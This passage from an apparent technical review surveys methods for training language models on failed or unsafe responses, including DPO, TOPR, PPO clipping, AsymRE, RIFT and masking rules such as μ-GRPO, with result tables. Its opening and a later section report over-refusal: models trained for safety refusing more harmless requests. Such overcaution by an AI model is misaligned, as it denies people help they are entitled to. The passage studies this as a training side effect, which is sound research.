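DPO made the models much harder to misuse, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers in general. On Gemma 2, which the paper uses to illustrate displacement, the preferred responses became markedly less likely. In the refusal experiment, the lost probability had gone mainly to harmful answers, but here it evidently did not. This is probably because most of the negative examples in the refusal experiment were refusals, whereas a dataset built from safe and unsafe answers will more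 often penalize the unsafe ones.

The choice of β also matters. On Llama 3.1, DPO with β = 0.01 caused a severe collapse in quality, after which the rate of harmful answers no longer measured safety. The update weight may explain this. It falls to a tenth of β only when the gap between the two log ratios reaches about 2.2/β, which is 22 when β is 0.1 but 220 when β is 0.01. With the smaller β, the loss therefore pushes the two responses much further apart before the updates weaken.

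Cherednichenko and Klypa's remedy, Suan, adds a term that pulls both responses back towards their original probabilities. For a response with probability ratio ρ, the size of this pull is

β · |ρ / (1 + ρ) − ½|

where β now sets the strength of the pull. At the four standard ratios, the pull is 0, 0.41, 0.49 and almost 0.50 times β. It counteracts displacement directly, because it grows as a response falls even if the gap between the two responses stays the same. It never exceeds half of β, so it can't overwhelm the rest of the training. It also applies to the rejected response, whose probability settles where the pull balances the penalty instead of falling indefinitely.

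Suan came close to DPO on safety without the same loss of helpfulness, and it remained stable at every β the researchers tried. The main comparison is somewhat biased towards Suan, because they tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the other methods.

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, found that DPO can affect refusals differently in models trained on similar data. They first trained models on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, then ran DPO with 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 10,000 for harmless ones. A refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer for harmful prompts, and a helpful answer was preferred to a refusal for harmless ones.

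| Model | Harmful prompts refused, before → after DPO | Harmless prompts refused, before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Three of the four models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO, even though the pairs for harmful prompts were clearly distinct. Half the training data explicitly penalized refusals, and that penalty could have spread from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so displacement may not be the cause. That explanation fits the two Qwen models fairly well, but it fits ALLaM less well, because ALLaM lost four points on harmful prompts and gained almost nothing on harmless ones. The study did not track the probabilities of the preferred responses, which would have helped settle the question.

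A fall in refusals also overstates the rise in harmful answers. A human audit for the same study found 44 responses to harmful prompts that were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with some unsafe content, and ten were confused answers or safe redirections.

### Other recent remedies

Researchers still disagree about which part of preference training to change. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO as tending to drive both responses' probabilities to zero, and replaces the measure of distance from the reference model used to derive the DPO loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that displacement is concentrated on a few outlier tokens and adds a term that mainly corrects the unlikely ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization* changes the optimizer instead of the loss, so that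 negative updates grow more slowly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

Other remedies change how training uses ambiguous pairs. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses them only as evidence about which direction of change is better, without applying a preference loss to them. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026), Pang, Zhu and colleagues apply DPO to pairs whose quality scores differ clearly, then train in the ordinary way on the preferred responses from the rest. About 7,400 pairs in UltraFeedback fell into this second group.

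On Llama-3-8B, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 16.8% with DPO to 36.7%. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, it lowered the win rate from 20.4% with DPO to 16.6%. The cut-off must also be chosen carefully, because the AlpacaEval 2 win rate dropped to 2.6% when the researchers moved about half of the dataset into the second group.

None of these tests measured refusals, but the last method would suit the refusal experiment well. When both answers in a pair are refusals, it would train the model on the preferred one as an ordinary example of how to refuse, without penalizing the other. A developer would still have to remove the pairs in which both answers are harmful, since training on the preferred one would teach the model to give it.

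## Tapered off-policy REINFORCE on mathematics problems

Unlike preference training, which needs two responses to every prompt, reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response, so it suits an archive of failures that have no better answer attached. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) found that the simplest method of learning from stored responses collapses for the same reason as gradient ascent. Their replacement, TOPR, trains normally on successes but weakens the push against each failure as the model becomes less likely to produce it. They tested it on school mathematics, where a program can score every answer.

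### REINFORCE on stored failures

Suppose a model μ wrote the stored responses, and each has a reward R of 1 for a success or −1 for a failure. Applying REINFORCE to them without any correction maximizes, on average,

Σ(successes) μ(y) · log π(y) − Σ(failures) μ(y) · log π(y)

where π is the model in training and the prompt is left out for brevity. The first sum is ordinary training on the successes. The second is gradient ascent on the failures, and it grows without limit as the probability of any one failure approaches zero.

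Fresh samples limit this push, because the model seldom produces a failure that has become rare, while a stored dataset keeps repeating it.

### Importance sampling and the taper

Importance sampling, a standard correction, multiplies each update by the probability ratio r = π(y) / μ(y). A stored failure y appears with frequency μ(y), so its weighted frequency is μ(y) · r = π(y), the rate at which the current model would produce it. The weighted updates therefore match those of fresh sampling on average.

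The ratio r also causes problems because it is a product over all the tokens. If each of a failure's 200 tokens rises from a probability of 0.88 to 0.90, r is about 90, and that response gets 90 times the normal weight. But a correct answer that has become unlikely gets a tiny weight, so the model is slow to learn the answers that most need reinforcing.

TOPR gives every success a weight of 1, whatever its ratio, and every failure a weight of min(r, 1):

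Δθ = +η · ∇ log π(y) for a success

Δθ = −η · min(r, 1) · ∇ log π(y) for a failure

To find the objective behind these updates, Le Roux and colleagues define a taper function with a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

- f(r) = a · (1 + log(r/a)) if r is below a
- f(r) = r if r is between a and b
- f(r) = b · (1 + log(r/b)) if r is above b

Each stored response contributes R · f(r) to the objective. The gradient of r is r · ∇ log π(y), and the gradient of a · log r is a · ∇ log π(y), so the update weight is r when r is between a and b, a when r is below a, and b when r is above b. TOPR sets both limits to 1 for successes, and uses a = 0 and b = 1 for failures. As a failure's ratio r falls from 1 to 0, its contribution rises from −1 to its maximum of 0.

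The paper proves that the lower limit for failures has to be exactly zero. If the limit is a = 0.01, the weight stops falling when r reaches 0.01. Below that, the failure contributes −0.01 · (1 + log(r/0.01)), which grows without bound as r approaches zero. Training is then gradient ascent again, at a hundredth of the speed. A developer might still stop before any damage appears, but the loss no longer prevents that damage.

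The table compares the weights for a failure at the four standard ratios, with a fifth row for a failure that has become ten times more likely. The PPO weights are for a clipping setting of ε = 0.2.

| Probability ratio | Uncorrected REINFORCE | Plain importance sampling | TOPR | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
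| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |

At low ratios, TOPR's weight is about half of NPO's with β = 1. The score of a single failure then drifts with the logarithm of the number of steps, by the same calculation as for NPO.

### PPO clipping

PPO limits the ratio by clipping. For each response it maximizes

min(r · R, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · R)

where clip moves any ratio outside the range to the nearest end of it. For a failure with R = −1, this equals −r as long as r is at least 1 − ε, so the update weight is r. Below 1 − ε it is constant, and the gradient is zero. Nothing limits the weight when r is large, because the minimum then selects the unclipped term.

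With ε = 0.2, PPO's clipping stops penalizing a failure once it has become 20% less likely. This works well when developers collect new responses every few steps, but on a fixed dataset most failures soon stop contributing to training. Clipping also can't restore a failure's probability if updates on similar responses push it further down.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, tested whether importance sampling or clipping keeps such training stable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, using GRPO, which clips each token's ratio in the same way. Removing the importance weights made almost no difference, even though a failure's tokens then get full weight until their ratio drops to 0.8 and no weight after that. A sudden cutoff can therefore keep training as stable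 as a gradual taper does. Plain REINFORCE, which has no clipping, collapsed.

The researchers also lowered the bottom of the clipping range from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised the top from 1.2 to 3. This made training faster, but it also made training unstable when all the data came from the initial model, which is the setting that most resembles a developer's archive.

Clipping doesn't balance successes against failures either. *BAPO* (2025) finds that failures dominate the gradient in PPO-style training, partly because models write longer answers to hard questions and partly because they fail more often early in training. Raising only the upper clipping limit did not solve this.

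### Results on GSM8K and MATH

Le Roux and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 8B write 16 answers to each of GSM8K's 7,473 training problems and 32 to each of the 7,500 in MATH, which come from high-school competitions. They then trained the model for a single pass over its own answers, without early stopping or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

The paper compares four methods on GSM8K. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved accuracy at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of its outputs were invalid, meaning they lacked the phrase "The answer is", which the scoring program looks for. PPO stalled because most of the stored answers soon fell outside its clipping range. DPO, trained on up to 16 pairs of right and wrong answers per problem, did better than PPO but finished well below tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR). TOPR was the only method that greatly reduced invalid outputs.

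REINFORCE collapsed even though the model trained on each stored answer only once. Only about a third of the answers were failures, so there were about twice as many positive updates as negative ones, but this did not prevent the collapse. In unlearning, too, ordinary training on retained data often failed to prevent collapse.

Discarding the failures kept training stable, but accuracy was substantially lower than with TOPR. Training on the failures helped most on problems the model rarely or never solved. TOPR nearly doubled the original model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH. These results agree with Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalties alone can improve mathematical reasoning, and extend it to stored answers.

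### The best share of successes

Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance between successes and failures by subtracting a baseline c from every reward. A success then counts for 1 − c and a failure for 1 + c. If a fraction p of the dataset are successes, their effective share is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

With equal numbers of each and c = 0.7, for example, the effective share of successes is 15%.

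The researchers built two GSM8K datasets of 50,000 answers, one with 10% successes and one with 50%. In both, accuracy peaked when the effective share of successes was about 10–20% and dropped markedly when it was above 50%. The best range was similar on MATH. The most accurate models started training with four to nine times as much weight on failures as on successes. As the failures became unlikely, the taper reduced their influence.

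Such a mixture works only if the successes keep their full weight. When penalties far outnumber successes, training also lowers the probability of correct answers, much like likelihood displacement in preference training. Truncated importance sampling applies min(r, 1) to successes as well, so it gives correct answers less weight as they become less likely, which is when they need more. It did badly when successes were scarce, while TOPR recovered. However, its best accuracy was slightly higher than TOPR's, so keeping full weight on successes may slightly lower accuracy when the mixture is well chosen.

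In a longer experiment, the researchers alternated between generating answers and training on them. For each problem, they kept only the first correct answer out of 64 attempts and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. GSM8K accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% when they sampled uniformly from all the answers. The method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where the model initially produced few correct answers.

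### A stress test of the upper limit

Plain importance sampling matched TOPR's accuracy in the standard setup, so that result leaves open whether the importance weights on failures need an upper limit of 1. But Le Roux and colleagues found that without the limit, gradients grew steadily as the model moved away from the one that had written the data. A common safeguard, which scales down any gradient longer than 1, had hidden this growth.

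When they raised that threshold to 100 and increased the share of failures to 60%, TOPR still improved on the original model. With plain importance sampling, 31% of the outputs were bad by the end of training, compared with 12% for the original model.

The test supports capping the importance ratio, but it doesn't show that capping it for failures in particular helps. Plain importance sampling leaves the ratio uncapped for successes too, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of capping successes from that of capping failures.

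### Wrong sums and harmful acts

Mathematics is a low-risk setting for testing penalties because wrong answers do no harm. If training concentrates a model's probability on one stock reply, its accuracy also falls at once, because that reply doesn't solve the problem. In safety training, the stock reply might be a refusal, which would receive full marks on every dangerous request. The developer would notice the damage only by testing the model on harmless requests.

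Preventing unsafe behaviour can also require more reliability than solving mathematics problems. When a failure becomes a hundred times less likely, TOPR's push against it falls to a hundredth of its original strength. That is reasonable if the aim is a higher average score, but a developer might want the chance of an agent deleting a customer's database to fall by much more than a factor of a hundred. Collecting new responses from the current model restores the full push, but only against harmful acts that still appear in the new sample.

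Incident records may come from another model, which raises a further difficulty. In the main experiments, the model generated every answer itself at the start of each training round. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical problems when a different model supplies the data. The current model may give another model's failure an extremely low probability from the outset, in which case TOPR would barely train on it. To calculate the ratio, the developer also needs the probabilities that the other model assigned to its own response.

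*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent model called ROME, nonetheless applies TOPR's treatment of failures beyond mathematics. Its stated reason is the same as in the mathematics experiments, that large numbers of failures can shift probability onto useless tokens until the model collapses.

### Long responses

Like NPO, TOPR is sensitive to length because its ratio covers the whole response. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) note in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that the variance of such ratios typically grows exponentially with the number of steps. TOPR caps very large ratios but leaves very small ones unchanged, so it could ignore most of the failures in a set of long agent trajectories.

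Calculating a separate ratio for each token, as GRPO does, avoids these extremes but ignores the ratios of earlier tokens. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) shows that the exact correction for a token is the product of its own ratio and those of all the tokens before it. A token may have a ratio near 1 even though the current model would almost never write the text before it. Training then updates the model strongly on a context that has become very unlikely.

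The MinPRO method multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio earlier in the response. This lowers the weight of tokens after an unlikely step without multiplying thousands of numbers together. In mathematics tests with three Qwen3 models, MinPRO was more stable than GRPO on outdated data and reached higher peak scores. Other methods discard whole outdated sequences.

### Lowering the baseline

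A developer can also stabilize REINFORCE by changing the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called AsymRE, which maximizes the average over stored responses of

(R(y) − V) · log π(y)

with a baseline V slightly below the average reward. It uses no probability ratios. On fresh samples the baseline affects only the noise in the updates, but on stored data it affects what the model ends up producing.

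The softmax calculation shows how. Suppose again that each possible response has its own logit, and let V̄ be the average reward of the stored data. The average change in the logit of response y is

η · [μ(y) · (R(y) − V) − (V̄ − V) · π(y)]

If V equals V̄, the second term disappears and every logit moves at a constant rate forever, as under gradient ascent. The response with the largest μ(y) · (R(y) − V) eventually gets all the probability. If V is lower than V̄, the second term holds back a response as it becomes likely, so several responses can keep nonzero probability.

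An example from Yao and colleagues has three options with rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, which make up 30%, 60% and 10% of the data. With the baseline set to the average reward, 0.58, the logit of the second option rises by 0.132 per step and that of the best option by only 0.042, because the best option is rare in the data. Training ends with all the probability on the second-best option.

Arnal and colleagues prove a formula for the end point when the baseline is lower. With a baseline of 0.3, the formula gives the second option in this example a probability of 0.91 and the best option 0.09. The best option is still uncommon, but it can be sampled and rewarded in a later round.

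The researchers tested the effect on language models by training Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, with rewards of 1 and −1 and new data every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline at the average reward collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline 0.1 lower were stable. If half the answers to a problem are correct, this small adjustment raises the weight of a success from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the weight of a failure from 1 to 0.9.

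### What the lower baseline adds

Arnal and colleagues reason that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, since it might never have produced them. Later papers give a different explanation for why a lower baseline helps. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ · log π(y) to the objective for every stored response, whatever its reward. The added term is equivalent to ordinary training on the whole dataset, so it pulls the model towards the one that generated the data.

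Le Roux and colleagues derive the same pull, and Yao and colleagues show that with enough samples it amounts to a KL penalty for moving away from the older model. Cao and colleagues interpret the pull as pessimism. In their analysis, the lower baseline has the same effect as judging a model by the least favourable rewards that fit the data, which keeps the model from overrating responses the data barely cover.

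Their guarantee applies only to a version of AsymRE with an additional KL penalty, and it assumes that an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state. This assumption holds when a model only writes text, but often fails for an agent that uses websites or other software.

The pull also applies to the failures, so in a safety dataset it would train the model slightly towards the harmful responses while the rest of the loss pushed it away from them. At a shift of 0.1 the push is much stronger, with a net weight of 0.9 in the earlier example. But that weight stays constant as the failure becomes unlikely, so the objective is still unbounded. Le Roux and colleagues point out that a baseline can guarantee stability only if it is as low as the smallest reward, and at that point the failures with that reward no longer affect training.

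AsymRE's runs were probably stable partly because they received new data every 250 steps, and failures that had become rare would largely disappear from the next batch. With a fixed archive, those failures stay in the data, so a taper seems safer because it directly limits how much each one contributes.

The taper probably also explains why the two methods work better with opposite baselines. AsymRE's penalties never fade, so it needs a lower baseline, which shifts weight towards successes. TOPR's penalties do fade, and it works best when failures have most of the weight at the start.

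### RIFT's linear penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, reach a similar taper without storing any probabilities from the model that generated the data. They keep the usual log probability for successes but penalize failures by their probability itself. For a failure with reward R, the loss is

|R| · π(y)

and its gradient is |R| · π(y) · ∇ log π(y). The update weight is therefore |R| · π(y), which approaches zero with the response's probability. Since π(y) equals μ(y) · r, this is TOPR's weight for ratios up to 1, multiplied by a constant for each response.

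Liu and colleagues justify the change by proving that the gradient of the usual penalty grows without bound as a failure becomes unlikely. That is true of the derivative with respect to the probability, but the gradient with respect to the logits stays bounded. The linear penalty helps because its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks toward zero as the failure becomes unlikely.

The RIFT experiments used models' own answers to mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and −0.2 for wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks after training on MATH problems.

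| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 29.0% |
| Correct answers only | 25.6% | 45.8% |
| DPO | 31.0% | 40.7% |
| RIFT | 37.0% | 48.7% |

It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the wrong answers. A long response has a tiny total probability, so an implementation that used that probability as the weight would hardly train on long failures. Averaging over tokens would avoid this. The learning rates also differed, at 0.00001 for training on correct answers only and 0.000002 for RIFT, which could account for part of the gain.

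Changing the penalty had little effect. With rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for wrong answers, the smaller model averaged 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, differences within the variation between runs. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but the same result would also be likely if the failures contributed very little.

Like TOPR, RIFT treats each response as a single unit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a long solution may fail because of one small mistake, in which case the penalty also falls on all the correct steps.

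## Discarding outdated negative samples in large-scale reinforcement learning

Training runs that keep generating new responses have much the same problem as runs on a fixed archive. In a large run, the model has often changed by the time it trains on a response it wrote, and the failed responses can again destabilize training. Some developers now discard the most outdated failures instead of reducing the penalty on them.

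### How new responses become outdated

*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why large runs become off-policy. The first is that generating long responses is slow, and adding hardware doesn't make a single response finish sooner. Developers therefore generate a large batch, split it into parts and update the model on each part in turn, so the model has already changed several times by the last part. If generation and training run at the same time, several versions of the model may write different parts of one response.

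The second reason is that developers use one program to generate text quickly and another to train, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. The gap is wider in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their component networks for each token, because the two programs may select different ones.

Let μ be the probability that the generating software gave a token, π_old the probability that the training software computes for the same model, and π the current model's probability. The token's probability ratio then splits into two factors:

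π / μ = (π_old / μ) × (π / π_old)

For example, if the three probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.36, the software accounts for a factor of 0.9 and later training for a factor of 0.8. The combined ratio is 0.72.

Training can collapse because of outdated responses or because of differences between the software used for generation and for training. Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, generating text at lower numerical precision than they used for training. Without a correction for the software difference, training collapsed quickly even though every response was new. When they made two or four updates per batch, so that some responses came from an older version of the model, training also collapsed early unless they used both clipping and a technique that makes the training software reuse the experts chosen during generation.

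### DeepSeek-V3.2's rule

DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, its report on a large open-weight model released that December, describes a rule that covers both causes. The rule multiplies each response's term in the GRPO loss by a mask M. For a response of T tokens with advantage A,

M = 0 if A < 0 and (1/T) · Σₜ log(μ(yₜ) / π(yₜ)) > δ

M = 1 otherwise

The sum uses a single response to estimate how far the current model has diverged from the model that wrote it. Training ignores the whole response if it scored below its group's average and this divergence exceeds the threshold δ. Responses at or above the average are always kept. The stated reason is that a model learns most from its own mistakes, whereas failures it would no longer produce can mislead or destabilize training.

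The evidence for the rule is thin. The report says the rule improved stability in some training runs that would otherwise have been unstable, but its account of the rule includes no measured comparison or value for δ.

Dividing by T makes the rule much less sensitive to length than TOPR's taper. If δ is set to 0.1 for illustration, the rule drops a failure once its tokens have become about 10% less likely on average. Suppose a failure has 200 tokens, and all of them become less likely at the same rate. When the ratio for the whole response reaches 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the ratio for each token is still 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. The mask doesn't drop the failure at any of these points, and GRPO still applies nearly its full weight, whereas TOPR's weight has fallen to 0.0001 by the last one.

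Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CARM* that the average can also hide large changes. If one token becomes ten times more likely and another ten times less likely, the logarithms of the two changes cancel. In one real response of 8,619 tokens, the average size of the changes was almost ten times the size of the signed average. Their method takes the absolute value of each logarithm before averaging.

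They also tested whether to drop only outdated failures, using their own score on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Dropping both outdated successes and outdated failures gave 75.6% on three years of AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 60.3% for dropping only the failures. On a coding benchmark, the figures were 50.6% and 42.2%. In the paper's main comparison, the model reached 70.4% on AIME with no mask, so dropping only failures may have been worse than using no mask on AIME, although it did better than no mask on code.

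One possible reason is that advantages within a GRPO group sum to zero, so removing only failures leaves a surplus of positive updates. The threshold was also strict, since the two-sided version discarded about half of all responses in the mathematics runs. A looser threshold would disturb the balance less, so this result doesn't show whether DeepSeek's rule works.

### Taking 1,024 updates from one batch

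Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, looked for the point at which outdated responses become harmful. GRPO runs typically make about four updates from each batch. The researchers made 1,024, each using eight responses to each of 32 mathematics problems, so one batch held about 262,000 responses. Switching far less often between generating and training would save a lot of time if the model could still learn from such old data.

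With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving at a fairly low accuracy because more and more tokens fell outside the range and no longer contributed to training. With a wider range of 0 to 5, the model made strong early gains but then collapsed.

With a lower limit of zero, clipping never stops the updates that make a failed response less likely. Each token's update is weighted by that token's probability ratio, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely. The loss therefore tapers the updates token by token, rather than across the whole response as TOPR does, and this did not prevent the collapse.

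In the runs that collapsed, the average ratio of tokens with a negative advantage fell sharply. In stable runs it stayed near 1. To find out which updates did the damage, Tian and colleagues looked for the first token in each failed response whose ratio was below 0.0001, and removed different parts of the response from the loss:

| Part of the failed response removed | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
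| Only tokens with ratios below 0.0001 | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first of these, except others below 0.0001 | Stable |
| All tokens after the first of these | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The very unlikely tokens were thus a warning sign, and the damage came from the more ordinary tokens after them.

### The probability of reaching a prefix

Tian and colleagues attribute this to the prefix, the text before a token. As Lei and colleagues showed in their MinPRO work, the exact off-policy weight is a token's own ratio multiplied by the ratio of its prefix, but GRPO leaves out the prefix ratio. Suppose a failed solution began with the word "Assume", which had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it and has since dropped to 0.00005. Once "Assume" is in place, the old and current versions of the model both give each of the next 100 tokens a probability of 0.9.

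| Token | Own ratio | Prefix ratio | Exact weight | GRPO's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Assume" | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Each of the next 100 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

GRPO penalizes each later token 10,000 times too strongly, giving these tokens a combined weight of 100 instead of 0.01. Removing the token "Assume" from the loss changes almost nothing because its weight is already tiny.

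These penalties have little direct benefit, since the current model hardly ever starts a solution this way. But the later tokens may be ordinary words and valid algebra, which the model produces elsewhere using the same parameters. Penalizing them can therefore have side effects on text the model still writes.

Tian and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the mismatch between the prefixes in the data and those the current model would write. If a share m of the training tokens comes after such unlikely prefixes, and the average prefix ratio there is at most r, a measure called the chi-square divergence is at least

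m(1 − r)² / r

With m at 1% and r at 0.0001, this is about 100, even if every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. The evidence that such a mismatch causes collapse comes from the masking experiment, which used one model, and not from the theorem.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *FlashREINFORCE*. They measured how much the probability of each token had changed since generation, and applied the same threshold either to single tokens or to the average over a whole response, for both successes and failures. When they dropped single tokens, a small Qwen model's score on a mathematics test peaked at 51.9% and had fallen to 26.3% by step 1,237. When they dropped whole responses, training was still stable at step 2,160.

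### Accuracy and speed of μ-GRPO

Tian and colleagues built a method called μ-GRPO on these findings. It uses the wide clipping range and ignores any failed response that contains a token with a ratio below 0.0001. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests after 4,096 updates' worth of training, with total training time in brackets.

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 updates per batch | μ-GRPO, 1,024 updates per batch |
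|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% (22.7 h) | 18.3% (19.3 h) | 22.9% (18.6 h) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% (23.7 h) | 41.8% (17.9 h) | 48.0% (18.1 h) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 29.5% (20.5 h) | 25.5% (13.3 h) | 29.7% (12.4 h) |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.3% (58.2 h) | 41.2% (23.6 h) | 48.2% (25.9 h) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% (61.9 h) | 60.2% (54.5 h) | 68.6% (51.3 h) |

μ-GRPO trained about 1.5 times as fast as standard GRPO on average. Its accuracy was similar or better on four models and two points lower on Qwen3 8B. In a coding test, it scored 38.6% after 45.7 hours, compared with 39.3% after 98.9 hours for GRPO. The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, which would hide any decline late in training.

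The mask removed few tokens, between 0.2% and 4% on average depending on the model. Removing more tokens by raising the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.1 reduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 48.0% to 45.2%. The mask also does not keep old data useful indefinitely, since taking all 4,096 updates from a single batch gave 45.7% accuracy.

DeepSeek's rule and μ-GRPO miss different cases. In a failed response of 1,000 tokens, with δ again set to 0.1, one token might have a ratio of 0.0001 and the rest a ratio of 1. The average divergence is then only 0.009, so DeepSeek's rule keeps the response, while μ-GRPO drops it. If every token instead has a ratio of 0.85, the average is 0.16 and DeepSeek's rule drops the response. μ-GRPO keeps it because no single token's ratio is low enough, although the model is now more than 10⁷⁰ times less likely to produce the full response.

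Both rules would discard many records in an archive of incidents caused by other models. Discarding them protects the current model's abilities, but the model then learns nothing from them. If the current model might still cause a similar incident in its own way, the developer would need new examples of it.

### Balancing successes and failures

Masking outdated failures doesn't correct an excess of failures in the data. *BAPO* traced the dominance of failures partly to their length, and Hu and colleagues show how differences in length unbalance the advantages. Suppose a success of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a failure of 3,000 tokens has −0.5. The two cancel when averaged over responses, but the average over tokens is −0.25 because three quarters of the tokens belong to the failure.

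In their experiment, about 150 updates with token averaging lengthened responses from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens, and 45% of them hit the length limit. When each response had equal weight, only 17% did. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, however, dividing by length kept training stable but lowered accuracy.

BAPO instead changes the clipping range at every update. It starts with limits of 0.6 and 1.2 and raises them in small steps, to at most 0.9 and 3, until successes supply at least 40% of the loss. Raising the upper limit lets training reinforce tokens in successes even after those tokens have become more likely. Raising the lower limit makes training stop penalizing tokens in failures sooner. In an earlier test with fixed limits, reducing the lower limit hurt accuracy and made the model's output less varied, which supports raising it.

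The gains over GRPO were modest. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 84.6% to 87.1% on AIME 2024 and from 78.8% to 80.0% on AIME 2025. Each exam has 30 problems, so the second gain amounts to less than half a problem. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 and 3.3 points on the same two exams.

The target of 40% seems to conflict with the TOPR experiments, in which accuracy peaked when successes had only 10–20% of the initial weight. The prefix problem may explain part of the difference. TOPR's taper reduces the penalty on every token of a failure once the whole response is unlikely, so it can safely start with more weight on failures. Under token-level clipping, the later tokens can keep their full weight even then. The experiments also used different models and data, and nobody has compared the two methods directly on this point.

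### Training only on recent failures

Penalizing failures is much less dangerous when the failures are recent. Zhu and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training it with penalties alone. The table gives more of their results, showing the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
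|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training on failures alone came close to PPO and GRPO on single attempts and did better than both with 256 attempts. Qwen3-4B trained this way with its reasoning mode off reached 94.0% on MATH in one attempt, almost the 94.5% it scores with reasoning on. Training it on successes alone made it worse.

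These experiments made only four updates per batch, with the usual clipping, so failed samples had little time to become outdated. When Tian and colleagues ran μ-GRPO with four updates per batch, its mask never removed anything, which suggests that prefixes rarely become very unlikely in so few updates.

The factor 1 − p in each update also protects common words and routine steps. If the model assigns a word a probability of 99%, penalizing a wrong answer that contains the word barely changes that probability.

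These protections did not last. Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on failures alone. Adding successes at a tenth of the weight prevented this decline. The experiments were also limited to Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) add in *AGPO* that single-attempt accuracy may improve slowly when training uses only penalties, and that a weak model may have no good alternative to the penalized answers. Their method combines a group-based advantage with a fixed extra penalty of −1 for every failure, so unlike GRPO, it still penalizes answers when every answer in the group is wrong. In safety training, this would matter for prompts that the model always answers harmfully, although the penalty alone might only replace one harmful answer with another.

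Discarding every failure can also hurt performance. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve math problems with a Python tool. After 700 steps, the model trained on both successes and failures averaged 36.2% on three tests and called the tool about three times per problem. The model trained only on successes averaged 9.8% and had stopped using the tool. Leaving out failures can't be the only cause of lost tool use, because in a GRPO run that included them, the model also stopped calling the tool, though it still scored 30.3% at step 600.

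## Tool-using agents whose good and bad trajectories share steps

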